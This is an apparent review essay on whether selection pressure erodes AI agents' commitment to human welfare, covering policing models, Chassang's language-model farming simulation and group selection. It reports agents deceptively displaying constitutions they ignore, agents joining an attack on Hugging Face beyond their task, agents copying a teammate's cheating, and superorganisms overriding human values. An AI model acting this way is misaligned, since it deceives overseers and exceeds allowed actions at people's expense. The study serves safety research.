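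Targeted support is therefore more effective if people set it up before they give up control. If they start later, selection will already have worked against helpful lineages. Some may no longer exist, and the rest must grow back from a smaller base.

### What the model leaves out

The most uncertain quantity is *p*. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that would have eliminated every AI instance people did not restore, so the value of the hedge is unmeasured. They also usually assume that agents adopt the favoured aligned share immediately, but in their simulations this can take centuries.

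The model bases human growth on assumed benefits and harms and leaves out production, wages and prices. It also sorts people into two inherited types, whereas real people learn from one another and create institutions that can pay for checking. The result on public goods is therefore more a warning about unpaid, voluntary checking than a forecast of what societies will do.

The "people" who did the restoring in late 2026 were mostly developers, who had good reason to restore whatever earned money. That counts as accurate targeting only if the most profitable agents are also the ones that help people. Where clients profit from harm to outsiders, as drivers did from lenient emissions tests, support could go mainly to harmful agents. The model does not cover this case because it assumes that targeting is never worse than chance.

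### Learning rules of conduct from people

Human support can also shape an agent through learning. Brennan and colleagues call this socialization, and their companion paper compares agents that learn this way with agents that assign fixed weights to tasks and rules of conduct.

If the value of a task has any effect on the choices of an agent with fixed weights, a large enough value makes the agent break the rule almost every time, even in situations where people never reward a violation. For example, an assistant might refuse to share a confidential document until the request became urgent enough. A learning agent responds only to how often people have rewarded each choice, so raising the stakes does not change its behaviour.

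When later training rewards only finished tasks, an agent that has learned to follow a rule first breaks it long before breaking it becomes its usual behaviour. The table gives Brennan and colleagues' calculations for an agent that starts with no preference between following and breaking a rule, and then learns never to break it.

| Times people rewarded the rule | Task-only cases before violations become as common as compliance | Task-only cases before a first violation is more likely than not |
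|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

A hundred times more experience delays the reversal a hundredfold but delays the first violation only about ninefold. The last column assumes that an observer checks one copy each time. If 100 copies were working at once, the first violation after 1,000 lessons would probably come within 4 cases instead of 37. An agent that gives recent experience more weight is even easier to change. If each case moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, violations become as common as compliance within 7 cases, no matter how long people had trained it.

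Small neural networks showed the same dependence on memory. Brennan and colleagues trained some networks to predict which choice people would reward, then moved them to an environment that rewarded only task completion. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule about 12% of the time after 21 cases of each situation. Networks that trained only on the newest case broke it more than 99% of the time after an average of 3.5 cases. The networks were far simpler than a language model, so the numbers may not apply to one. The result still gives developers a reason to keep training on examples of good conduct while they teach new skills.

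A built-in prohibition resists such training, but a mistaken prohibition can end the lineage. If people reward breaking the rule in 5% of cases, a lineage that never breaks it lasts 20 cases on average, because unrewarded copies leave no descendants. The danger is smaller if copies that refuse a task lose only some of their support. In that case, Brennan and colleagues find that a learning agent can follow the rule without exception while the evidence supports it, and revise it later. Their agents can only complete the task or follow the rule, so they cannot ask a person what to do when the two conflict.

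## Policing: agents that punish or exclude violators

People may stop checking which AI agents help them, or fail to keep up as the number of agents grows. The agents could do some of this checking themselves. If they buy from one another or work in teams, they can refuse to deal with any agent that lacks the human-welfare constraint, and an agent without partners earns little. Such policing protects cooperation that burdens individuals in insect colonies and human groups. But a colony gains when its members cooperate, whereas AI agents that enforce the constraint on one another grow more slowly as a result.

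### Policing in groups that gain from it

In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, Frank (1995) wanted to explain how the first replicating molecules formed cells. Parasites that took a group's benefits without contributing should have outcompeted the other molecules and broken up the group.

In Frank's model, the members of a group draw on a shared resource. Each competes with some intensity *z* and puts some effort *a* into policing. Competing harder wins a member a larger share but reduces the output of the whole group. Policing shields part of the resource from competition, and each unit of effort costs the member *c*. A member's fitness is

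[*ā* − *ca* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*] × [1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*]

where a bar marks the group average. The left bracket is the member's share, and the right bracket is the group's output.

Without policing, selection pushes *z* to 1 − *r*, where *r* is relatedness within the group, and the group produces only a fraction *r* of what it could. If relatedness is 0.2, competition destroys four-fifths of the potential output. Policing spreads if its cost, *c*, is less than 1 − *r*. At the same relatedness and a cost of 0.1, members end up policing fully, and average fitness rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Frank (1996) notes that low relatedness favours policing more than high relatedness does. Close relatives already hold back from competing with one another, so policing raises their output less.

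Insects provide the best evidence that policing works. In many species of ant, bee and wasp, most workers have functioning ovaries but lay no eggs. When a worker does lay, the queen or other workers often kill the egg. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared nine species of wasp and the honeybee. They measured how effective policing was by how much less often workers' eggs survived than the queen's, and they counted the workers with active ovaries. The table gives five of the ten species.

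| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Egg-laying workers, colonies with a queen | Egg-laying workers, colonies without a queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Saxon wasp | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| *Polistes chinensis*, a paper wasp | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Across the ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94), and the relationship held after Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for shared ancestry. If workers were voluntarily giving up reproduction to help their relatives, more closely related workers should lay less, but in colonies with a queen they laid more. The expected pattern appeared only in colonies without a queen, where workers do not police. Losing the queen also removes the colony's other source of eggs, so the honeybee's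 increase from 0.07% to 36.4% probably overstates the effect of policing alone.

*Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* describes two ways worker insects can benefit from policing. Workers may be more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and a colony may be less productive when its workers spend their time laying eggs. For the honeybees in the table, a worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons and about 0.15 to the average fellow worker's son. An AI agent that polices the human-welfare constraint gets neither benefit, because the people it protects carry no copies of its policy and its fellow agents become less productive when they comply.

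### Who pays the punisher

Even in a group that gains from cooperation, punishing is a burden that members can leave to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, describe "second-order free riders", who cooperate but do not punish. They benefit from the cooperation that punishers maintain without sharing the burden, so they gradually replace the punishers. If the group punishes these free riders too, some members can leave that punishment to others, and the same problem recurs at each further level.

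Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modelled a strategy that punishes everyone who fails to follow the rule, including those who fail to punish. Once this strategy is common, each member does best to comply as long as being punished is worse than complying. This holds whatever the rule requires, which explains the "anything else" in the title. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples of what punishment can stabilise.

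Henrich and Boyd found the endless chain of punishment logically sound but thought it "seems like a mathematical trick", because they doubted that people really punish those who fail to punish non-punishers. They proposed that people also copy whatever most others do. Conformity alone would protect costly cooperation only if people gave it more weight than copying the successful. Protecting punishment takes much less, because members who usually comply leave little to punish. The weight that conformity needs is roughly

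error rate × cost of punishing / cost of being punished

If members break the rule by mistake 2% of the time, and a punisher loses a quarter as much as the member it punishes, a weight of 0.5% is enough.

*The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson, 2003) also relies on the low cost of punishing rare violators. Suppose helping costs 2% of income, and punishing a violator costs 2% of the income from that encounter. If 1% of the population are violators, helping still costs 2%, but punishing costs only 0.02%. Selection against punishers is then so weak that competition between groups can keep them in the population, because groups with punishers cooperate more and do better.

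Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that punishment can evolve without competition between groups. They say the standard models make punishers react to every offence, which overstates the losses from punishing, and assume that offenders never reform, which understates the benefits. When occasional punishment leads offenders to cooperate, the individual who punishes can gain more than they lose.

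Group competition and the reform of offenders favour punishers only if the punishers or their groups gain from the cooperation. Chassang points out that AI agents get no such gain from the human-welfare constraint, and he uses a model to examine whether policing can still work.

### The farming game

Chassang imagines an economy in which AI agents make all the production decisions. People write the agents' first constitutions, the principles that guide their choices, and have no control afterwards. Half of the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and they need both crops to make beer. Each period has three stages:

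1. Every farm plants and harvests its crop.
2. Chance pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. Each sees the other's constitution and decides whether to trade. If both agree, each gets beer, and if either refuses, neither does.
3. Each farm sends a share *s* of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion.

A fixed number of farms then die. The surviving farms take over the vacant sites, with chances proportional to their investment, and pass on their constitutions. In the mathematical version, every successful trade gives each farm one unit of beer, so a farm's fitness is 1 − *s* multiplied by the proportion of partners with whom it trades.

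In Chassang's main examples, constrained farms send half their beer to people, a far heavier burden than the 2% or 10% used in earlier calculations. Altruists, which share but trade with anyone, would fall from 99% of the population to half in fewer than seven generations.

### Why ordinary enforcement unravels

Suppose every farm shares half its beer and refuses to trade with farms that do not. A lone selfish farm cannot trade, so it cannot expand. But a farm that shares without checking its partners loses nothing, because every farm it meets shares and none requires it to check. If a few selfish farms are present, it even does better than the enforcers, because it can also trade with the selfish farms. Farms that do not check can therefore become more common, and selfish farms then find partners.

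A further rule, against trading with farms that do not check, protects the first rule, but then the further rule needs protection too. Chassang proves that this problem remains for any finite number of levels. Nobody enforces the highest rule, so farms can drop it without penalty, and the next rule down then loses its protection. An all-selfish population, by contrast, resists every rare mutant. A farm that shares has less to invest than its neighbours, and one that refuses selfish partners has almost nobody to trade with.

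Chassang instead proposes a recursive norm, similar to Boyd and Richerson's strategy. A norm enforcer shares, checks its partners, and refuses any whose constitution is weaker than its own in any respect, including this rule of refusal. A farm that drops a single rule loses all its partners except other rare mutants. A population of norm enforcers is therefore evolutionarily stable.

This protection fails if selfish farms become too common, because each farm trades only with its own kind. If a fraction *p* of the farms are norm enforcers that share a fraction *s* of their output, and the rest are selfish, an enforcer's fitness is (1 − *s*)*p* and a selfish farm's is 1 − *p*. When enforcers share half their output, selfish farms grow faster once they exceed a third of the population. If enforcers shared only 2%, selfish farms would have to exceed 49.5% to grow faster.

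### Repeated mutation

Evolutionary stability concerns one small invasion of a very large population. In a finite population, mutants keep arriving and can pass the threshold by chance, so economists also use stochastic stability. They calculate the fraction of time a population spends in each state when mutations keep occurring, then let the mutation rate approach zero. A state is stochastically stable if its fraction does not also approach zero.

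Chassang applies this test to a population of *N* farms in which one farm is replaced at a time and mutations are equally likely in both directions. When mutations are rare, nearly all farms are of the same type most of the time, and the population occasionally switches. With ten farms and half the output shared, one selfish mutant among enforcers takes over with a probability of 2.6%. One enforcer among selfish farms does so with a probability of 0.005%. The enforcers' long-run share is

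(1 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹ / [1 + (1 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹]

which here comes to about 0.2%. The norm that repels every rare mutant thus accounts for one part in 500 of the long-run distribution. Enforcers lose so much ground because they share and refuse most trades even when they are a small minority.

The formula also shows how strongly the result depends on the amount shared:

| Share of output sent to people | Enforcers' long-run share, 10 farms | Enforcers' long-run share, 100 farms |
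|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 2% | 45% | 12% |

Enforcers do worse in a larger population in the long run, but this may take an extremely long time to matter. With 100 farms and half the output shared, a selfish mutant would take over an enforcer population only about once in 270 quadrillion attempts. The recursive norm could therefore last almost indefinitely if mutants arrived one at a time. It is in danger when many agents change at once, for example because a developer retrains a large model family, or when the mutation rate is high enough to keep a sizeable minority of violators in the population.

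Chassang considers equal mutation rates optimistic. A constitution can lose or weaken a rule in many ways, but a farm that has lost a rule is unlikely to rediscover it exactly. He allows that concern for people might partly return, since language models learn from texts about charity and business ethics.

### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) studied a related problem in human groups in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. They observed that punishers who act unconditionally are at a heavy disadvantage when rare and die out. In their model, punishers first signal that they are willing to punish, and do so only if enough others will join them.

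Chassang's pragmatic norm enforcers follow the same principle. While they are a minority, they trade with everyone and send nothing to people. Once they are numerous enough, they refuse to trade with other types, and at a higher threshold they also begin to share with people. In the example below, they start refusing at 50% of the population and sharing at 85%, and they reach the full share of one half at 95%. The figures in the example are fitness values from Chassang's formulas.

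| Enforcers' share of the population | Unconditional enforcer | Selfish rival | Pragmatic enforcer | Selfish rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

Pragmatic enforcers never do worse than selfish farms, and they do better once they are a clear majority. Chassang proves that, as mutations become rare, a population of these two types spends at least half its time with every farm pragmatic. The guarantee requires pragmatic enforcers to make up at least 50% of the population before they start refusing. If they will eventually share half their output, they must also make up two-thirds of the population before they share anything. With ten farms and the thresholds in the table, the same method gives them about 99% of the long-run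 distribution, compared with 0.2% for unconditional enforcers. Computer calculations also favoured pragmatic enforcers when unconditional altruists were added to the population.

People lose out from this resilience. They receive nothing below the 85% threshold, and if they depend on the beer, they may not survive until the enforcers recover. A pragmatic minority also behaves exactly like a selfish one, so it can accidentally lose its intention to share as easily as an agent that plans to compete first and help later. Chassang's two-type model includes such losses, but under its assumptions agents regain the intention as often as they lose it.

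### The simulation

Chassang then had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, make every decision in the game. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds. Farms also had to learn which seeds gave the best yields. Their only memory was the constitution, which could hold ten principles of up to 50 words each, so business knowledge competed for space with ethical rules.

In every round, 40 farms died and the survivors' investments determined which farms replaced them. For each farm, there was also a 25% chance that the program would pick one of the ten slots at which the model would write a new principle, based only on that farm's latest results. Every farm then revised its whole constitution. Chassang chose these high rates of turnover and mutation to save money by speeding up evolution.

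All farms in a run began with the same constitution, and Chassang ran each of four constitutions ten times:

- **Altruist:** return at least 50% of the beer to people.
- **Altruistic enforcer:** also refuse partners that do not commit to returning at least 40%.
- **Norm enforcer:** also refuse partners that do not require their own partners to be selective, including by a rule like this one.
- **Pragmatic norm enforcer:** return 50% if the partner commits to sharing with people, and 30% otherwise. Apply all the trading rules only if farms returned more than 40% on average in the last round. Otherwise require only that the partner return something.

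The table gives averages over the ten runs. Chassang's alignment share is the percentage of beer that farms sent to people.

| Initial constitution | Alignment share | Beer sent to people | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

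Harvests were nearly the same in all four treatments, but norm enforcers turned down so many partners that they made 23% less beer than altruists. Compared with the simpler enforcers, they produced about 2,750 fewer units and delivered 60 more to people, and that 60-unit gain could easily be chance. Pragmatic enforcers refused just as many trades as norm enforcers but delivered 25% more beer to people. Chassang attributes this to their being selective when it did not hold back their own growth.

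Sharing declined in every treatment. With full sharing and no refusals, people would have received about 8,500 units, so even under the pragmatic constitution they received only half the amount promised in its first principle. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the other three constitutions returned only about 6% of their beer. The norm enforcers lasted longer than the simpler enforcers and then collapsed faster, as the theory predicts for a type that does badly once it loses its majority. Few constitutions became openly selfish, but commitments to people weakened, became conditional, or were replaced by notes about seeds and growth.

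Mutation alone could account for much of this decline. A rule that occupies one of ten slots has a 2.5% chance of being overwritten each round, so even without competition only about 8% of lineages would keep it untouched for 100 rounds. Chassang did not run a version in which farms expanded at random, which would have separated the effect of competition from that of mutation. The differences between constitutions are better evidence of competition's effect, since the mutation rate was the same for all of them.

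The success of the pragmatic constitution is also hard to attribute to a single feature. In the theory, pragmatic enforcers share nothing when they are rare, but in the simulation they still gave away 30% when they met a partner that did not share, and the trading rules depended on average sharing rather than on the number of enforcers. Part of the advantage may have come from giving away less in these encounters, since a farm that gives away 30% invests 40% more than one that gives away half.

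Other models produced a similar ranking. In ten runs per constitution with the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the alignment shares were 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%. Chassang also ran two versions of the experiment with gpt-5-mini, once each. Pragmatic enforcers did best in both, but norm enforcers did worse than the simpler enforcers in one.

### Constitutions that other agents can read

Chassang's enforcers need to see a partner's constitution before they trade. A developer can publish one, as Anthropic does for Claude, but Chassang notes that outsiders may struggle to check whether it governs every decision. Proving that it does might require firms to reveal trade secrets.

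An agent that displays the right constitution but ignores it would defeat the recursive norm. If honest farms share half their output, this agent would trade with all of them and invest twice as much as each one does. Its type would grow from one farm in a million to half the population in about 20 generations. If the constraint took only 2% of output, this would take nearly 700 generations, and others would have more time to notice.

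Chassang suggests that agents could instead judge partners by their past choices. The noisy signals in Ely and Szentes would then force enforcers to tolerate small deviations or refuse many honest partners. The constitutions in the simulation already leave such a margin, since farms are instructed to return 50% but to accept partners that commit to 40%. A farm that aims for 40% has 20% more to invest and breaks no trading rule.

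The pragmatic constitution needs one more piece of information, the average share that farms returned in the previous round. Anyone who could falsify that figure could switch enforcement off by reporting a low number. If the false figure were too high, enforcers would keep refusing trades after losing their majority and lose the advantage of being pragmatic.

### Agents that need no partners

Refusing to trade hurts only agents that need the trade. Suppose norm enforcers share half their output, and a selfish farm can make some beer by itself. The selfish farm would spread among them if it could make more than half as much beer alone as with a partner. If the enforcers shared only 2%, it would have to make more than 98% as much. Agents can therefore police a constraint much more easily when it takes little of their output.

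Exclusion can also fail when violators can choose their partners. In the farming game, rare mutants starve because chance seldom pairs them with one another. But a developer that released a thousand unconstrained agents could let them trade among themselves. With half the output shared, they would grow faster than the enforcers if more than half of their meetings were with each other, however rare they were in the whole economy. Shunning, which Bowles and Gintis study as a punishment in human groups in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, has the same weakness if the people shunned can form a prosperous group of their own.

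Chassang accepts that policing cannot work if a few integrated producers do everything internally, but he does not think the small number of companies behind the leading language models is itself an obstacle. Many separate agents can run on one company's model, and each can follow its own constitution when it chooses partners. But these agents would share the model's faults, and an update could weaken all their constitutions at once, in which case the low odds of a single mutant taking over would offer little protection.

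### What the enforcers enforce

Punishment can stabilise almost any rule, so a population that reliably excludes violators is safe for people only if its rule still protects them. Agents could in the same way exclude every partner that gives resources to people. That norm would be easier to maintain than one that protects people, because agents that followed it would have more resources to invest.

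The change could come through small revisions. For example, "return 40% to humans" could become "return 40% to the community", and agents could gradually take this to mean other agents. Output that had gone to humans would then stay in the population and help the farms grow. Enforcers might refuse partners that still gave to people, because those partners contributed less to the community. In Chassang's simulation, farms were still refusing a significant share of trades at the end of the runs, after most of the sharing that the refusals were meant to enforce had disappeared.

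A strict recursive norm can also block improvements. Chassang considers one version that refuses any partner with a different constitution, and another that refuses only partners that care less about human welfare in at least one respect. If people found the original rule inadequate, the strict version would exclude agents with a better rule. The more tolerant version would accept them, provided that agents could distinguish an improvement from an excuse to care less.

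Agents can police violators by reporting them instead of excluding them. According to reports that Chassang quotes, one agent in the attack on Hugging Face wrote that breaking into the company's computers was clearly unethical and that it would not take part. Another recognised that the attack went beyond its task but continued because its peers were doing it. The first agent's refusal did not stop the others. Chassang proposes training agents to recognise misconduct, preserve the evidence and report it to people or other agents. He compares this to counterinsurgency, in which armies often depend on information from civilians.

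An agent gives up less by reporting a partner than by refusing to trade, because it can report the partner and still complete the deal. Reporting also lets people judge what harms them, which reduces the danger that agents will enforce the wrong rule. But someone must act on the reports. Chassang recommends keeping some of the most capable models out of general use, much as doctors hold certain antibiotics in reserve, so that misbehaving agents cannot adapt to the systems that people may need to contain them.

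## Competition between groups

A constrained agent may lose ground to unconstrained agents in the same firm or country, but that firm or country may still outgrow its rivals because so many of its agents help people. Biologists call this group-level selection, meaning change caused by some groups growing faster than others. Boyd and colleagues used it to explain how human groups keep members who punish violators. Group-level selection can also protect a human-welfare constraint, provided that the constraint helps the group grow.

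### Two firms with different agents

Suppose two firms run 100 agents each. The first has 90 constrained agents and the second has 10. In both firms, the growth factor for constrained agents is 10% lower than for unconstrained agents. The first firm is prospering, so in one generation its unconstrained agents triple in number while its constrained agents grow by a factor of 2.7. In the second firm, unconstrained agents grow by a factor of 1.5 and constrained agents by a factor of 1.35.

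The share of constrained agents falls slightly inside each firm. But the first firm ends up with 273 agents and the second with about 149, so the constrained share of all agents rises. If the firms instead do equally well, and unconstrained agents double in both, the constrained share of all agents falls.

| | Constrained share at the start | After one generation, first firm prospers | After one generation, firms do equally well |
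|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 90% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Second firm | 10% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Both together | 50% | 60.9% | 47.4% |

The Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues applied to a model's answers, can separate what happens within groups from what happens between them. For groups that start at the same size, it reads

*w̄* Δ*p* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of constrained agents in group *i*, *wᵢ* is the factor by which that group grows, *w̄* is the average growth factor, and Δ*p* is the change in the overall share of constrained agents. The covariance measures change between groups and is positive when groups with more constrained agents grow faster. The last term measures change within groups and is negative when the share of constrained agents falls within them.

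When the first firm prospers, the covariance is 0.249 and the within-group term is −0.020. Dividing their sum by the average growth of 2.11 gives a rise of 10.9 percentage points in the share. When the firms do equally well, the share falls because both the covariance (−0.032) and the within-group term (−0.018) are negative.

The covariance is negative in that case because the first firm has more slow-growing agents. Sorting the agents differently would not help. If all 100 constrained agents worked in one firm and all 100 unconstrained agents in the other, the constrained agents' overall share would still fall to 47.4%. Group-level selection protects a trait that makes the group grow, and helping people makes the group grow only if their welfare contributes to the group's success.

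Protecting human welfare can more easily bring a competitive return when agents compete in groups. An agent competing alone needs a return that its rivals don't get. In a group, the return can go to any member, including unconstrained ones, as long as other groups don't share it. For example, if a firm's agents protect a town's water supply and the town renews its contracts with the firm, the whole firm expands at its competitors' expense.

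In the example, the constrained share would hold steady at 50% if agents in the first firm grew about 14% faster than agents of the same type in the second. If the firms had started at 60% and 40% constrained, agents in the first would have had to grow 71% faster. Group-level selection is therefore weak when every firm has a similar mix of agents.

### Hens and bacteria

The best-known practical use of group-level selection is in poultry breeding. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir 1996) describes an experiment with White Leghorn hens that began in 1982. Researchers housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected them as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens housed alone. Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of the improvement in survival came by the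 third generation.

The cagemates were relatives, which made it easier for peaceable behavior to spread. They also contributed to the cage's result, because each hen that survived laid more eggs. People who benefit from an AI firm's restraint do not contribute to its growth in this way, unless whoever does the selecting decides to count them.

Selecting whole groups can preserve even a trait that does not help growth. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with 60 small communities of red and green bacteria, in which the green ones grew faster. Every two days the experimenters discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to found two new ones. Green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds when the experimenters chose at random, but both colours survived when they kept the communities closest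 to an equal mix. A regulator could likewise allow firms to expand only if their agents treated outsiders well, but it would need authority over all the firms.

*Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler, 2009) describes an experiment on competition between groups without a breeder to select them. The researchers engineered two strains of *E. coli*, producers and non-producers. Only the producers released a molecule that switched on resistance to an antibiotic in both strains. Non-producers grew faster than producers in every mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew larger. When the researchers pooled ten mixtures that had started with different proportions of producers, the producers' overall share rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

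The researchers had made the mixtures differ deliberately, but chance can also create such differences. Chuang and colleagues diluted a culture so heavily that each of 288 wells received only a few cells, and some wells happened to start with mostly producers. They let the cells grow, pooled the wells and repeated the process. Over several rounds, producers rose from 10% to more than 95% of the population.

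The producers' success depended on two conditions that AI firms may not meet. First, new groups had to form repeatedly. If the two firms in the earlier example kept growing without forming new groups, constrained agents would become a minority in the first firm after 21 generations, and the firm would lose whatever advantage they had given it. Second, the groups needed room to grow. When Chuang and colleagues considered cultures that grew until they could grow no further, those with 20% and 80% producers reached similar sizes, so the producers' advantage disappeared. Limits on energy or chips could have the same effect on AI firms.

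A group may also do better if its members help only when helping is worthwhile. De Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013), in *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, studied bacteria that cooperate to spread across a surface. Cooperation could benefit the bacteria despite the burden it placed on them, because it let the population expand. But unless the bacteria were closely related, selection did not favour those that cooperated all the time. Bacteria that adjusted their cooperation to circumstances got the benefit of expansion with less of the burden. AI agents could make a similar adjustment, but people might then lose help when it was most burdensome to provide.

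### How much the group must gain

In 2006, Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak calculated how large the benefit to a group must be for selection to favor helping. In their model, helping costs an individual *c* and gives the other members of its group a total benefit of *b*. Individuals reproduce one at a time, and higher payoffs make them more likely to reproduce. When a group reaches its maximum size, usually one of its members dies, but occasionally the group splits in two and a randomly chosen group dies out to make room.

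Helpers lose to selfish members within a group, but groups of helpers grow faster and split more often. If selection is weak, groups rarely split and nobody moves between them, selection favours helping when

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

where *n* is the maximum size of a group and *m* is the number of groups.

| Members per group | Number of groups | Benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.1 |
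| 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 101 |

Helpers do best when the population is divided into many small groups. In a large group, a selfish mutant's descendants have more helpers to exploit and replace, and when there are few groups, there is little competition between them to offset this.

Only benefits to other members of the group count towards *b*, so an agent that spends 2% of its income on people contributes nothing to *b* unless people give something back. If they give nothing back, no number of groups is enough. The returns to the rest of the group would have to exceed 2.2% of one agent's income with 100 groups of ten agents, and 22% with ten groups of 100.

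Movement between groups makes the condition harder to meet. The full version, in *Group selection and kin selection* (Lehmann, Keller and colleagues, 2007), adds the migration rate divided by the splitting rate to the required ratio. If agents moved to another group ten times as often as groups split, the required ratio would rise by ten.

Lehmann and colleagues also disputed Traulsen and Nowak's view that their process was distinct from kin selection. They derived the same condition from kin selection alone. They could do this because rare migration usually makes members of a group close relatives.

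The model also assumes that every group competes equally with every other. *The cancellation effect at the group level* finds this simplification throughout the existing models of group selection. In real markets, firms compete more with some rivals than with others. If constrained firms operated mainly in countries that required the constraint, they would compete mostly with one another, and one firm's success would come largely at the expense of other constrained firms.

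### Firms and model families

The leading AI models come from a few large companies, and by Traulsen and Nowak's formula, selection between groups is less likely to favor cooperation under these conditions. Rivals can also copy a successful company's tools and methods without adopting its constraint, so the advantage it gained through good conduct soon spreads to them.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models how people use AI for creative work. Heavy users let AI produce most of the work, while light users take suggestions from it and produce the work themselves. The heavy users do better at first, but their results resemble one another, so the next generation has fewer unusually good ones to learn from. In a comparison between populations of each kind, the light users overtook the heavy users after 18 generations.

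Heavy use still took over when anyone could copy anyone. Lighter use won in a simulation of three groups where 85% of people's encounters were within their own group. In other simulations with different settings, it spread only when that figure was above about 90%. The model is about people's habits. Lighter use needed nearly closed groups even though it benefits the group that adopts it, and a constraint based on human welfare may not have that advantage.

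Rainey (2026) points out in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that firms vary and compete but, unlike hens and bacteria, do not ordinarily reproduce. AI could change this. If a firm's routines, accumulated knowledge and training methods were all held in portable AI systems, someone could copy them into a new firm that closely resembled the old one. Competition would then favour the firms that produced the most offshoots. Rainey expects that such firms would select, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines, so people would adapt to the AI more than it adapted to them.

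A model family is a more natural group, since its members share an inherited policy. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered software that would be cheap to copy and would imitate human brains closely enough to replace human workers in almost every job. He argued that selection would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He extended the argument to other intelligent programs and compared these groups to social insects in a 2010 talk, which the Oxford Martin School announced as *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

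If one exact copy of an agent shuts down and this lets two others run, the policy they share becomes more common. A family of identical agents can therefore cooperate closely without any concern for people. Shulman warned that superorganisms' capacities and coordination could make them more likely to override human values, though he thought superorganisms might also help solve global coordination problems.

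If every agent in a family were an identical copy with the same constraint, no unconstrained member could outgrow the others, and the within-group term of the Price equation would be zero. But the family would still grow more slowly than an unconstrained family that cooperated just as well. Copies would also start to differ as they learned from different work, which would weaken the protection against selection within the family. Vaid's agents often copied a teammate's cheating, which shows that agents can also break a rule together.

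### Rivalry between states

States have historically had strong reasons to look after their people, because those people pay taxes, work and fight. A government whose AI agents keep its citizens healthy may gain a larger economy and a stronger army than its rivals. As AI systems take over more of the work and the fighting, the state gains less from its people's welfare.

The remaining disadvantage could matter quickly. Suppose two countries have AI economies of equal size, and one enforces a constraint that shrinks its AI economy relative to its rival's by 2% each generation, with no offsetting benefit. Its AI economy would be half the size of its rival's after about 34 generations. This would take between eight and nine years at four generations a year, or 34 years at one. If military strength depended on the size of the AI economy, the constrained country's government would come under pressure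 to drop the constraint long before then.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an early sign of such pressure, because the department treated limits on the use of Claude as a risk to its operations. But the dispute is evidence about one customer's demands and does not establish that countries without these limits outcompete those with them.

Competition between states may also narrow the constraint instead of removing it. A state can benefit when its agents protect its own citizens, but it may also benefit when they harm an enemy's citizens, so competition could preserve agents that do both. For competition to preserve a constraint that covers everyone, states would also have to benefit from not harming foreigners, for instance because harming them would end trade or alliances.

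Chassang thinks the lesson he draws from pragmatic enforcers also applies to governments that keep international agreements. A government could relax its constraint during a dangerous rivalry and restore it afterwards, but this has the same weaknesses as an agent's plan to compete first and help people later.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Independent organisms have sometimes joined so closely that they now reproduce as one, which biologists call an evolutionary transition in individuality. The cells of plants and animals, for example, arose when two ancient microbes united. One became the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. The partners no longer gain by outcompeting each other, because each leaves descendants only if the whole does.

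In September 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in PNAS that humans and AI could go through a similar transition. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises the idea as people providing reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub. It lists as early signs people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions, and AI's influence on their education, careers and choice of partners.

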